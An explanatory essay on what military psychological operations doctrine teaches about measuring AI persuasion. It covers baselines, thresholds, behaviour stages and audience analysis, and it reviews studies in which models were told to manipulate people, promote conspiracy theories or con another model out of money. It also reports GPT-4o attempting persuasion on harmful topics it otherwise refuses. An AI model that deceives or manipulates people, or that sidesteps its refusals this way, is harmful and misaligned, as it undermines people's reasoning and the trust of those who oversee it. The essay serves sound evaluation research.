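# What military psychological operations doctrine reveals about measuring AI persuasion capability

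## Military psychological operations and AI persuasion tests

Psychological operations (PSYOP) are the planned use of messages and actions by armed forces to influence the attitudes and behaviour of foreign audiences. The best-known example is leaflets that tell enemy soldiers how to surrender safely, but soldiers in this field also run radio stations, send text messages and talk to village leaders. AI persuasion tests are much newer. They measure how well a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can change what people believe or do. In both fields, people need to work out how much a message contributed to any change in its audience. Armies have written official manuals on this problem, which they call doctrine, for decades.

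In the United States, the Army supplies most of the specialists in psychological operations (PSYOP), while the Navy and Air Force lend ships and aircraft for broadcasts and leaflet drops. A regional commander proposes a programme and the Secretary of Defense approves it. *Psychological Operations* (2010), the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual that sets out these arrangements for all the services, defines PSYOP by purpose, so an air strike that terrifies people counts only if its main purpose is to influence them. US PSYOP forces may not target US citizens anywhere in the world, so when they help after a disaster at home, their job is to inform the public, not to influence it.

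### Doctrine and its names since the Second World War

American interest in psychological operations has risen with each war and fallen after it. Alfred Paddock, a retired Army colonel, traces this pattern in his chapter of Goldstein and Findley's *Psychological Operations* (1996), an Air University collection. By 1941 only one officer on the War Department staff had psychological warfare experience from the First World War. General Eisenhower ordered the creation of a psychological warfare branch in North Africa in November 1942, and by February 1944 it had grown into a division of the Allied supreme headquarters in Europe. Demobilisation then dissolved nearly all of this, and when North Korea attacked in June 1950 the Army had a single operational unit. During the Korean War, a new radio and leaflet group often produced more than 200 million leaflets a week. By 1967 the Army had a group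 of four battalions in Vietnam, but by the mid-1970s its entire active psychological operations force was one understaffed group at Fort Bragg with antiquated equipment.

Joint doctrine for psychological operations grew out of President Reagan's 1984 directive to the Pentagon to rebuild the capability. A 1985 master plan listed over 200 remedial actions, and the first of its themes was a common doctrine. The Joint Chiefs published that doctrine in 1987.

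The January 2010 manual still had "psychological operations" (PSYOP) on its cover. Five months later, as Paddock reported in *PSYOP* (2010), Admiral Eric Olson, the head of US Special Operations Command, announced that the military would replace the term with "military information support operations" (MISO). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Information Support Operations* (2011) is the January 2010 manual under the new name, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Information Support Operations* (2014) is a full revision. Army units took back their old name in 2017, but their work was still called MISO. A spokesman said that "PSYOP forces conduct MISO" in Army Times' *The Army's psychological operations community is getting its name back* (2017).

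On 2 December 2025, the Secretary of War made PSYOP the official name again, effective immediately (Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations*, 2025). According to the order, the 2010 renaming was meant to describe the work more accurately and avoid "misleading or negative connotations". The Army has also merged its information operations officers into the Psychological Operations branch, and *The U.S. Army's Bold New Approach to Psychological Operations and Cognitive Warfare* (Wasickanin, 2026) reports that the first class of the transformed course graduated in April 2026. A critic in Small Wars Journal (2026) counted seven renamings in forty years and saw no need for another.

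All this matters to evaluators mainly when they look for documents. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy* still listed the current joint manual, numbered 3-53, under a MISO title in March 2025, and only holders of a military access card can open the manual. Outsiders have to work from the 2010 and 2014 manuals and the Army's own public manuals.

### The seven phases

The 2010 process has seven phases, and the 2014 revision changed only the name of the last, from "evaluation" to "assessment". Mine clearance is one of the peacetime tasks that PSYOP units support, so a unit might, for example, run a programme to get farmers to report unexploded shells.

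In planning, the first phase, staff turn the commander's aim into a supporting psychological objective, which is the specific behaviour they want from one audience. Here, they want farmers who find a shell to telephone the clearance team. They also decide how they will judge success. In target audience analysis, which has eight steps in the Army's current procedure, analysts ask whether farmers are able to telephone, why they don't already, and whether messages could reach and persuade them. In series development, staff design a set of messages and actions for that objective and audience, and choose the media. During product development, they make prototypes and run a pretest, a trial on a small group, to find out whether farmers understand the poster and accept its argument. Staff then submit the series for approval through a chain of command that begins with the commander of the unit that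 made it. During production, distribution and dissemination, the posters go up and the announcements are broadcast on the radio. In evaluation, the seventh phase, staff check whether farmers are telephoning.

Staff set the criteria in the planning phase, before they create the message, then refine them during audience analysis and apply them at the end. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that quantifiable criteria for measures of effectiveness (indicators of whether the audience changed) are "required for every PSYOP campaign". This seems to guard against picking a flattering measure once the results are in, but only partly, because the Joint Chiefs also tell staff, in the same passage, to adjust the criteria as necessary throughout the campaign.

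The instructions for the evaluation phase itself run to only two paragraphs. Staff should judge a series against the background of competing information, spontaneous events and other things outside their control, and report trends towards the objective. The instructions do not explain how to separate the effect of the poster from the effect of, say, a fatal accident in the next village, and they do not mention a comparison group. The Department of the Army's *Influence Process Activity* (2024), a manual on audience analysis, calls assessing the effectiveness of influence "a complex task" and accepts that soldiers must frequently rely on judgement.

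### Persuasion, manipulation and three kinds of AI test

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, define persuasion as an intentional effort to influence another party's opinions, beliefs or behaviour through communication. They include both rational persuasion, which openly engages a person's reasoning with arguments and evidence, and manipulation, which exploits that reasoning covertly, for example through deception. A model with a high persuasion score may therefore have argued honestly or lied, and readers can tell which only from the details of the test.

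Military writers classify messages differently. In the opening chapter of the volume that Goldstein and Findley edited, Frank Goldstein and Daniel Jacobowitz sort propaganda by its declared source. It is white if the producer takes responsibility for it, grey if it names no source, and black if it purports to come from somebody else. These categories do not depend on truth, since white propaganda can be false and grey propaganda true. They hold that overt American material has to be factually correct, though they allow it to be "economical of the truth". The declared source does not settle whether a message is manipulative. A signed leaflet full of true but hand-picked facts is white propaganda, and whether it is also manipulation depends on how the omissions affect the reader's judgement. Anyone who borrows a military example for an AI test therefore has to reclassify it by how the message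 influences the reader.

Evaluators measure AI persuasion in three ways, one of which is automated tests with no human audience. The tested model writes a text, debates other models, or talks to a model playing the person it is trying to persuade. The score may come from a language model that grades the attempt, from the belief the simulated person reports, or from a simple rule. In MakeMePay, a test from OpenAI, the tested model plays a con artist and its score is the amount of money the other model donates. Such tests are easy to repeat across many models, and researchers can use them to study forms of manipulation that would be unethical to try on people. But they assume that a simulated person reacts as a real one would. Dementaviciute and colleagues also found that nine such tests agreed only weakly on which models persuade best.

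Experiments on people avoid that assumption. Participants read what the model wrote or talk with it, and researchers then measure their beliefs or behaviour. These experiments cost more, and they can't cover the most dangerous topics. People can also act as judges instead of as the audience, which measures something different. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers ranked language models above human debaters, but a formal adjudication of the arguments placed the models much lower.

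In field studies, researchers send messages through the channels people ordinarily use, where other things compete for their attention, and count actions they take in daily life, such as signing up for a service or voting. Of the three families, field studies most closely resemble the evaluation of a PSYOP campaign, because the audience may never notice the message.

Developers and regulators are the main users of the test results. A company tests a model to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards, usually by comparing the results with its own risk threshold. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite Google DeepMind as a developer that now checks for manipulation before deployment. They also cite the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which the providers of the most capable models commit to assessing harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. A regulator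 reading such an assessment has to decide whether the provider has kept that commitment.

### The terms of measurement

A measure of performance counts what the persuader did. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Information Operations* (2023) gives the example of a unit that produced and distributed all 500 of its planned leaflets. NATO staff also use a separate category, the measure of activity, for raw volume, but in an AI test both would be something like the number of conversations held. The 200 million leaflets a week in Korea are a figure of this kind, which cannot tell us whether any soldiers surrendered. A measure of effectiveness indicates whether the audience changed in the intended way. The 2014 manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff requires measures of both performance and effectiveness for every programme, and gives increased surrenders or defections as examples of the latter.

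It is easy to confuse measuring what a force does with measuring how it changes behaviour. The Department of the Army objects to the joint doctrine term "MISO objectives" for this reason. MISO is what the force does, so measuring MISO objectives "will only provide measures of performance". The Army instead measures the change in behaviour that the supporting psychological objective describes.

An invented case illustrates the remaining terms. A model holds 1,000 conversations with adults about flu vaccination, and the measure of effectiveness is the share who then get vaccinated. The baseline is the level before the effort, say 30 per cent last winter. The threshold is the level that will count as success, say 35 per cent. This winter, 36 per cent of the people who talked to the model get vaccinated. NATO staff are told to look for change from the baseline, which here is a rise of six points.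 The result is also above the threshold, so it counts as a success.

A randomised experiment adds a comparison group. The researcher randomly assigns half the volunteers to talk with the model about flu and half to talk with it about cookery, so the groups differ only by chance and in the subject of the conversation. Suppose 32 per cent of the cookery group also get vaccinated, perhaps because of news coverage of a bad flu season. The effect size, which is the difference between treated and untreated people, is then four points rather than six. For attitudes, researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. A five-point difference on a scale with a standard deviation of 25 is an effect size of 0.2.

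### Assessing a campaign and assessing a capability

All these terms carry over from armies to AI laboratories, but the two use them to answer different questions. An army evaluates a campaign to learn what it achieved with a particular audience in a particular place. An AI evaluator wants to know, generally before release, what unknown future users could achieve with a model.

An Afghan case in the 2014 manual of the Joint Chiefs of Staff shows how much the question of whether an operation worked differs from the question of how persuasive its messages were. To disrupt the insurgents' messaging, a task force timed print, radio and face-to-face messages to the insurgents' own publicity cycle, and combat and intelligence units worked alongside it. Reports afterwards described confusion in the ranks and many fighters leaving. If these reports are accurate, the commander learned that the combined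 effort worked, which is what a commander needs to know. But they are very little help in judging how persuasive the broadcasts were, because the combat units, the timing and the mood of that audience also affected the result. Failure is just as ambiguous, since a campaign can fail because its transmitter breaks down, regardless of the quality of its messages.

Researchers deliberately remove such circumstances from a capability test. Every participant reads the text because the researcher gives it to them. The result may therefore overstate the model's effect on a distracted public. It may also understate what a determined user could get out of the model over many attempts.

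A model can refuse to persuade, a complication with no real counterpart in the military manuals. Evaluators therefore separate ability, how well a model persuades when it attempts the task, from willingness, how often it attempts it. Dementaviciute and colleagues score refusals as zero to describe the model as deployed, and exclude them to describe how it performs when it complies. Both measures are legitimate, but the second is closer to the relevant capability if the concern is a malicious user who gets around the refusals.

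Doctrine does include some forecasting. Army analysts forecast for commanders how an audience will behave, and the Department of the Army treats these forecasts as probability estimates that improve as data come in. But each forecast concerns one audience, with the persuader fixed. AI evaluators mostly hold the audience constant and vary the persuader, as when they run fifteen models through the same task. Most AI persuasion evaluations therefore resemble the phase-four pretest, a trial on a few people before anything is released, more than they resemble the military's evaluation phase.

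## Deciding what the test is meant to show

Before trying out a message or a model, testers have to say what result they are looking for. "This model is persuasive" is too vague, as is "increase support for the government" for a PSYOP unit, because two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether it had come true. The US Army has a procedure for turning such phrases into something countable. Most of the procedure carries over to AI tests, but so does an ambiguity in its main worked example.

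### From an aim to a countable behaviour

In its 2024 manual on audience analysis, the Department of the Army tells soldiers to ask two questions about any draft supporting psychological objective. Can someone count how often the behaviour occurs? Will data collectors know from the description exactly what to look for? If either answer is no, the soldier has to rewrite the objective. In one example, the commander wants less sectarian violence. The objective for an invented militia's reserve fighters is that they desert, and the objective for its senior leaders is that they order their subordinates to stop the violence. Desertions pass both tests, but orders pass less easily because few outsiders would hear them.

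The Department of the Army also warns soldiers not to confuse a behaviour with its outcome. A fall in casualties from roadside bombs is an outcome, and better-armoured vehicles could cause it without any persuasion. The behaviours to aim for are fewer people planting bombs and more people reporting them.

*Assessing and Evaluating Department of Defense Efforts to Inform, Influence, and Persuade*, a reference book from the research organisation RAND (Paul, Yeats and colleagues, 2015), describes a quick check on whether an objective is clearly worded. Ten data collectors watch videos of people doing various things and say which ones show somebody achieving the objective. If eight or nine of them agree, the objective is clear enough. An AI evaluator could do the same with ten colleagues and a stack of transcripts. "The participant signed the petition" would pass this check, but "the participant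 came round on immigration" probably wouldn't.

Military objectives that involve influence need to be spelled out in more detail than physical ones. Paul and colleagues compare "destroy that bridge" with "get that formation of enemy troops to surrender". Officers share an understanding of what a destroyed bridge is and roughly what it takes to destroy one. For the surrender, somebody has to specify how many soldiers must surrender, by when, and whether those who drop their weapons and go home count. AI evaluators need to be similarly specific, because researchers have no settled sense of what a "persuaded" person is.

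### The six stages and the election example

A behaviour that can be counted may still be far from what the audience does now. The Department of the Army therefore divides progress towards the behaviour into six stages: awareness, understanding, a favourable attitude, a preference for the behaviour over the alternatives, the intention to do it, and the behaviour itself. Soldiers set a threshold for each stage and turn to the next once the audience reaches it, but they keep monitoring the earlier stages in case the audience slips back.

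*Intermediate Objectives and Incremental Behavior Change*, an article by the Army doctrine writer Courter (2023), gives the clearest reasoning for such steps. Courter complains that US forces try to replace an unwanted behaviour with its opposite in a single move, and proposes instead "intermediate psychological objectives", a sequence of smaller behaviours that planners work out backwards from the one they want. For example, before people can vote they must register, and before they register they need a reason to and a safe way of getting there. Each step depends on the one before. If insurgents accept a ceasefire and enter talks but then reject the terms, they may go back to fighting. All of Courter's steps are behaviours, whereas the Army's six stages include states of mind.

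The manual's fullest example is an election. The audience is the voting-age men of an invented Blue Tribe in the town of Patriotsville, where tribe members have been saying publicly that the interim government cannot hold a safe vote. The baseline is past turnout, which was 30%, and the threshold is a "50% increase over baseline". The Department of the Army then gives an indicator and a threshold for each stage.

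| Stage | What soldiers look for | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Men discuss the election in public | 50% more discussion on social media than at baseline, over two months |
| Understanding | Men accept election materials | 30% of the audience "presented with" materials |
| Attitude | Men speak well of the election in public | 60% of their social media activity about elections is positive |
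| Preference | Men attend a rally | Fewer than 10% of those attending are there to protest |
| Intention | Men register to vote | 70% register |
| Behaviour | Men vote | 80% vote |

A 50% increase from 30% turnout could be a relative increase, to 45%, or an increase of 50 percentage points, to 80%. The last line of the example gives the target as 80%, so the increase is presumably in percentage points. But that target conflicts with the intention stage. If men must register before they vote, a town where exactly 70% register meets the intention threshold but cannot reach 80% turnout. A 45% target is compatible with that threshold, since only about two-thirds of the registered men would need to vote, but it contradicts the last line. If turnout rose to 55%, the unit would beat the 45% target by 10 points but miss the 80% target by 25.

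A failing effort could meet some of the other thresholds. A rally that draws twelve people, none of them protesters, satisfies the preference stage. The 30% at the understanding stage could be the share of men who accept a leaflet when soldiers offer one, or the share to whom soldiers offer one. The second is a measure of performance, and neither shows whether anybody understood the leaflet.

The increase is ambiguous only because the baseline is itself a percentage. In the manual's second example, the Department of the Army wants adolescents to stop collecting explosives from unexploded shells. Soldiers can't easily count how often adolescents do this, so they count deaths instead. There were eight in the previous six months, so a 50% decrease unambiguously means a decrease to four. But if deaths happen independently at an average rate of eight per half-year, chance alone will produce four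 or fewer in about one half-year out of ten.

Even Paul and colleagues are imprecise in a passage on the need to be specific, where they ask whether a turnout campaign wants an increase of "Five percent? Ten percent?" A few pages later they write of raising turnout from 50 to 60 per cent, which is a clearer way to state the goal because it gives both the starting point and the target.

### What "50% more persuasive" can mean

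AI developers run into the same problem when they compare models. If an old model changes the minds of 30% of the people who talk to it, a new one that is "50% more persuasive" might change the minds of 45% or 80%. Researchers also often report odds, which are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not, so the phrase could instead mean that the odds are 50% higher.

Google DeepMind's manipulation study shows how much these figures can differ for the same result. In one part of *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their view of a public policy from 0 to 100. Some participants then read cards that argued one side, while others discussed the policy with Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to use manipulative tactics. Among people who started out neutral or already on the side that the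 cards or the model argued for, 312 of 666 card readers (46.8%) ended with a stronger view, as did 371 of 660 people who talked to the model (56.2%). The difference is 9.4 percentage points, or a relative increase of 20%. The odds were 312/354 (0.88) for card readers and 371/289 (1.28) for those who talked to the model, which gives an odds ratio of 1.46 that a careless reader could report as "46% more persuasive".

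The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of the shares widens when the effect is large. In the finance part of the study, the share of people who strengthened their view nearly tripled, from 16.8% to 49.1%, but the odds ratio is 4.76. All of these figures are correct, and Akbulut and colleagues publish the counts needed to calculate them. Evaluators can avoid confusion by stating the two shares and the difference in percentage points.

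The definition of a change needs the same care. Participants counted as having strengthened a view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so a person who started at 60 had to reach 80. People who started on the other side counted as having flipped if they crossed the midpoint. Under that rule, a move from 5 to 49 doesn't count, even though a move from 49 to 51 does. Any threshold has this problem to some extent, which is a reason to report the average movement in points as well.

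### The chain from message to outcome

An objective can be perfectly clear and still be useless. Paul and colleagues describe a "tip line to nowhere", a military effort to persuade local people to report suspicious activity by telephone. After a few months the calls were coming in, and the staff considered the effort a success. Somebody wrote the tips in a logbook, but nobody had arranged to check them or pass them to the authorities.

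RAND's remedy is a logic model, a written chain from what a team puts in, through what it does and produces, to the changes it hopes for in the audience and the world. Each link comes with a reason for expecting it to lead to the next. The tip line's chain would have been: people hear the appeal, people call, staff check the tips, the police act on them, and attacks fall. Anyone who wrote that down would have noticed that the third link, checking the tips, was missing. Paul and colleagues also want staff to treat each link as a hypothesis and test it as they go. If calls come in but attacks don't fall, staff then know to examine the links between the two.

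An AI evaluator can write the same kind of chain for a threat. Suppose the worry is that a campaign could use a model to swing a local election. The campaign asks the model for persuasive messages, and the model complies. The messages reach voters, who read them. Some voters change their minds, stay changed until polling day and vote accordingly, and there are enough of them to alter the result. A typical laboratory test, in which paid volunteers talk to a chatbot and then rate their views on a slider, provides evidence on only two of these links, that the model complies and that people change their minds. For each of the other links, the evaluator should record whether there is separate evidence or only an assumption. Otherwise a high score could be mistaken for evidence that the model can swing the election.

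Military writers argue most about the link from belief to action, and they disagree about how well attitudes predict behaviour. Paul and colleagues don't settle the matter, but they strongly prefer a behaviour as the final objective. They allow attitudes as intermediate objectives if staff check that changing them leads to that behaviour. AI researchers have now begun to check whether changes in attitude lead to changes in behaviour.

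### Attempts

Some AI tests stop before the first of the Army's stages because they look only at the persuader. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which tests what models will try to talk people into. Its 600 topics fall into six categories, from harmless facts to plainly harmful acts such as torture. The tested model is instructed to persuade a second model, which plays a sceptical human, over three rounds of conversation. A third model judges whether each message is an attempt at persuasion, but the test does not measure whether the simulated human is persuaded.

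The results concern safeguards. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, tried to persuade its partner on 59 of 100 plainly harmful topics, although it refused every time the researchers directly asked it to help with the same acts. Three human labellers checked a sample of messages, and the evaluating model agreed with their majority on 84% of them. Kowal and colleagues kept the verdict to yes or no because the evaluator was poor at grading intensity. When they told models to write at a given intensity on a 100-point scale, the evaluator did little better than chance at identifying the number, and it often answered 85.

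Kowal and colleagues argue that an attempt to persuade matters even if it fails, because the same message might work on somebody else, and a model can send it to a great many people. But an attempt is a measure of performance. A developer can infer from a high attempt rate that the model's refusals are weak, but not whether its arguments are persuasive.

### Attempts compared with effects

Akbulut and colleagues measured both, so their study is the best available check on whether one can stand in for the other. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, finance and health. A third of the participants read one-sided cards. Another third talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. The rest talked to the same model with the hidden goal, but instead of those instructions it was told not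 to deceive or make things up. Afterwards everyone gave their view again and had the chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

The researchers call the frequency of manipulation "propensity" and its success "efficacy". To measure propensity, they had another model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the model with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% from the model without them. Although the first model manipulated more than three times as often, it was hardly more successful on public policy. It strengthened the views of 56.2% of the relevant participants, compared with 55.1% for the other model. After talking to the first model, 40.3% of participants signed the petition and 14.7% donated, compared with 38.8% and 14.6% for the other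 model and 33.6% and 12.1% for card readers. Akbulut and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two models on any of these measures.

The results were different for the other topics. On finance, the manipulative instructions did help, with 49.1% strengthening their view compared with 41.7%. On health, people who talked to the model without those instructions were less likely to strengthen their view than people who read the cards. An evaluator could not have predicted these results by counting tactics in the policy conversations.

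The cards were one-sided, so the study measures what a conversation adds to a slanted leaflet and may understate the conversation's effect compared with no message at all. The count of tactics depends on a model judge that was right on 95% of clear examples but only 57% of deliberately difficult ones. The petition measure is also not fully independent of belief. The researchers always offered a petition that matched the participant's final view, and they counted signatures on the model's side. Only people who ended up on that side could add to the count, so some of the rise in signatures reflects the same change in belief.

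### Beliefs compared with what people would post

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. Those who had heard the case for the theory then had a second conversation, in which a model corrected the false claims.

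In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The researchers could not tell the sizes of the two effects apart, so the truth had no clear advantage. Ordinary GPT-4o did about the same. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11 points but raised it by only 4.6.

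How large the 13.6-point change looks also depends on the unit. Average belief started at 55, so Costello and colleagues also describe the result as a 25% change. They report it as 1.19 standard deviations too. That last figure is so large partly because the entry rule left a group who all started near the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the starting answers had been as spread out as in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 25, the same 13.6 points would have been an effect of 0.54 standard deviations.

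The fourth experiment added a measure closer to action. Before and after the conversation, 1,272 participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Five models rated which side each post took. The chatbots were four of the leading models at the time, and three of them moved belief strongly in both directions. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, which lowered its score. After conversations against a theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. But after conversations in favour, the three models that promoted the theories raised the share who would post in favour by at most 9 points, and the researchers could not rule out chance for any of them. With GPT-5.2, that share fell by 21 points.

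Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracy theories by 23 points when promoting them and lowered it by 17 when correcting them, so on a belief score it looks, if anything, better at promoting them. Yet its promotion added only 9 points to the share of people who would post in favour. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. The gap was just as large among people whose private belief had not moved towards the chatbot's side. Some people seem to have changed what they would say in public without first changing what they believed.

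Nobody published anything in this experiment, for obvious ethical reasons. In the Army's terms, then, the posts belong to the intention stage.

### Do beliefs predict behaviour?

If the six stages worked like a ladder, whatever changed attitudes most should usually change behaviour most. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) tested this on 14,779 British adults, whom AI models tried to persuade to sign real petitions. Its first study compared fifteen combinations of model and conversation type. The combinations that most increased support for a petition did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second study, which compared eight strategies, the correlation was 0.18. Filling the conversation with information about the issue increased support most but raised signing least,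 by 16 percentage points, compared with 24 for the most effective strategy.

With only fifteen points, the correlation is imprecise, and the true value could be around 0.5. But a developer who chose between models on belief scores alone would have had little reason to expect the same ranking for behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) includes an experiment with real charitable donations because of this gap.

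Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the change in attitudes came mostly from people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. This fits the Army's scheme, since the supporters had already reached the attitude stage and only needed prompting to act, while the others had not yet reached it. The stages may therefore be more useful for recording where people start than for predicting that a gain at one stage will lead to a gain at the next. An evaluator using them should record participants' starting positions and report results separately for each group.

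### The case for measuring belief anyway

Belief is still a useful measure, partly because people can report it on a slider in a few seconds. This let Costello and colleagues use the slider three times with the same person to see whether a correction undid the damage.

Belief measures are also more sensitive. In the DeepMind policy experiments, manipulative conversations raised the share of people with a strengthened view by 9.4 percentage points and the share who donated by 2.6. To have an 80% chance of detecting the belief difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 440 people in each group. Detecting the donation difference takes about 2,700 in each group. Akbulut and colleagues had roughly 1,200, so their failure to find a significant effect on donations is weak evidence that there was none. A developer who tests a new model every few weeks may only have the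 resources for the belief measure. That seems reasonable if the developer reports the result as a change in belief and occasionally runs a behavioural study to check whether such changes predict behaviour.

A belief can also lead to actions that nobody thought to measure. Paul and colleagues report this as an argument for attitudinal objectives, since people whose attitudes have changed will find their own ways of expressing them. The argument is stronger when the concern is harm. A person who comes to distrust vaccines may skip an appointment next year or discourage a friend from getting vaccinated, and researchers won't detect either by asking participants to sign a petition at the end of an experiment.

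Sometimes a belief is harmful in itself. Someone whom a chatbot has convinced that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft is worse off, even if they never mention it to anyone. Akbulut and colleagues go further and count manipulation itself as a harm, whether or not it works, because it bypasses a person's ability to reason. On that view, even the rate of attempts is worth measuring. But Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as they describe it, prohibits manipulative techniques only where these cause significant harm or are likely to. A company that wants to show it complies will need evidence about what people go on to do, or what happens to them, as well as what they report believing.

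## Choosing and describing the audience

A message that changes one group's behaviour may have no effect on another's. US soldiers choose and describe their audience through target audience analysis, which the Department of the Army calls "the cornerstone of the influence effort". AI evaluators mostly test whoever signs up. They would benefit from asking the Army's questions, but soldiers answer those questions with numerical ratings that have less support than they appear to.

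### The eight steps

| Step | What soldiers ask | What an AI evaluator could record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Audiences | Who performs the behaviour, and who influences those people? | Whom a model would have to persuade for the harm to happen |
| 2. Achievability | Could they do what we want, and how much would it matter? | Whether participants have the power to do it |
| 3. Conditions | What causes and rewards their present behaviour? | Starting views, and the reasons for them |
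| 4. Vulnerabilities | Which needs, traits or circumstances bear on it? | Traits that might make the effect larger or smaller |
| 5. Susceptibility | How open are they to changing? | What participants stand to gain or lose |
| 6. Accessibility | Which channels reach them, and do they trust those channels? | Where such people would meet the model |
| 7. Arguments | What conclusion would lead them to act? | The position the model has to argue |
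| 8. Assessment criteria | What would count as a change in this group? | The outcome and threshold for each group |

In the first step, soldiers separate primary actors, who perform the behaviour, from secondary actors, who influence them. In an election, voters are primary actors, and a tribal leader who tells people to stay at home is a secondary actor. Soldiers then sort both kinds into organisations, leaders, key communicators (people the audience trusts, whether or not they hold office) and demographic sets, such as factory workers aged 21 to 35. The Department of the Army warns that members of a demographic set may have very little else in common.

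In the third and fourth steps, soldiers work out why people behave as they do now. In one example, tribe members stay away from the polls because militias have threatened them. A leaflet on civic duty wouldn't help with that, but extra patrols might. Similarly, if participants in an AI test keep their money because they are short of it, a low donation rate is weak evidence about how persuasive the model's arguments are. Soldiers also cite a source for each condition where they can and mark their assumptions. Evaluators could usefully do the same when they describe the people a model might harm.

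Soldiers rate each channel's accessibility from one to five, based on how much of the audience it reaches and how often. They count viewers rather than television sets, so where there is one set for every 50 people and 25 of them regularly watch it, the reach is 50%. They also judge how much the audience trusts each speaker. In a fictional example set in a farming region, landowners trust the farm workers' leader much more than the minister of agriculture. AI evaluators face a similar question about trust when they decide whether to tell participants that they are talking to a machine.

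### Achievability and the ceiling argument

Achievability depends on how much control the audience has over the behaviour, what barriers it faces, and how much changing its behaviour would contribute to the wider aim. Analysts combine these judgements into one rating from one (not achievable) to five (very achievable), or give a zero if they know too little about the audience. The Army wants the invented militia's reserve fighters to desert, and rates them three because they are free to leave but their leaders may force them back. If an audience rates zero, one or two, the analyst should consider choosing another.

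The manual's most useful argument is about how much each audience contributes to the problem. In the Army's invented region, fighting between Red and White militias accounts for 90% of the sectarian violence. Blue militias account for at most the other 10%, so persuading every Blue fighter to stop would cut the violence by at most 10%, however good the messages were. If Red and White fighters gave up one attack in eight, the violence would fall by about 11%. The Department of the Army calls this contribution "effect size", which is different from the effect size that researchers report.

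The 10% ceiling covers only violence that Blue fighters take part in. If a Blue attack sets off fighting between Red and White, ending Blue attacks could reduce total violence by more than 10%. The Department relies on an indirect effect when it rates the reserve fighters, since it expects their desertion to demoralise other militias. It also writes that 10% of Blue militia groups take part in the violence, which is different from Blue fighters taking part in 10% of the violence, so anyone who uses the argument should check which of the two the figure refers to.

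An AI evaluator can use the same arithmetic to avoid exaggerating a threat. If only 5% of voters are open to changing their minds, even a perfectly persuasive model can move no more than 5% of the vote directly. Individual scores are capped too, since a person who starts at 95 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 5 points. The same model will therefore score higher on a sample of opponents than on a sample of supporters. The entry rule in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments gave every participant room to move in both directions, but it excluded the most committed believers and sceptics.

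### How far the ratings rest on judgement

The susceptibility rating also runs from one to five. It combines the rewards and risks that the audience sees in the new behaviour, how well the behaviour fits the audience's beliefs, and how credible the audience finds the source. An audience scores five if the reward is moderate to high, the risk is low, the behaviour fits its beliefs and the source is highly credible.

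But the scale has no place for a behaviour with both high rewards and high risks, as desertion seems to be. The reserve fighters might escape prison or death at the hands of government forces, but their own comrades might attack them for leaving. The Department of the Army rates the fighters two, a level it defines by low reward and low to moderate risk. That rating may well be sensible, given how much the fighters value loyalty to their tribe, but the analyst can't have reached it from the definitions alone.

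The Department acknowledges that recommendations and forecasts require subjective evaluations "based on the experience and intuition of the analyst". It reports no check on whether two analysts would give the same audience the same rating, or whether highly rated audiences go on to change more. Its reference list contains only military publications, though some of the underlying ideas come from academic psychology, such as the theory that people scrutinise a message more closely when the subject matters to them. But evidence for such a theory doesn't show that an analyst can tell whether an audience should be rated two or four.

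To test audience ratings, two analysts could rate the same audiences separately and record their ratings before a campaign began, and someone else could compare the ratings with the results. The comparison would have to include some low-rated audiences, because soldiers who always drop those audiences will never learn which of them they could have persuaded.

### SCL Group and Cambridge Analytica

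SCL Group, a British company, sold target audience analysis to governments and armed forces. Its offshoot Cambridge Analytica sold a related service to American political campaigns, offering to predict voters' personalities from data and tailor messages to them. Cambridge Analytica became notorious in 2018, when the public learned that it had obtained data from an app that harvested the Facebook profiles of up to 87 million people, most of whom had never used the app.

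The evidence that the service worked was poor. The New York Times reported in 2017 that, in an early test for Ted Cruz's presidential campaign, more than half of the Oklahoma voters whom the company had identified as Cruz supporters favoured other candidates. Its executives also conceded that they had not used personality profiles in Donald Trump's campaign, whose victory made the company famous.

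The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, examined the company's computers and reported in 2020 that the company had used mostly standard methods. Its models had some success with people whose data was used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that some staff also doubted the models.

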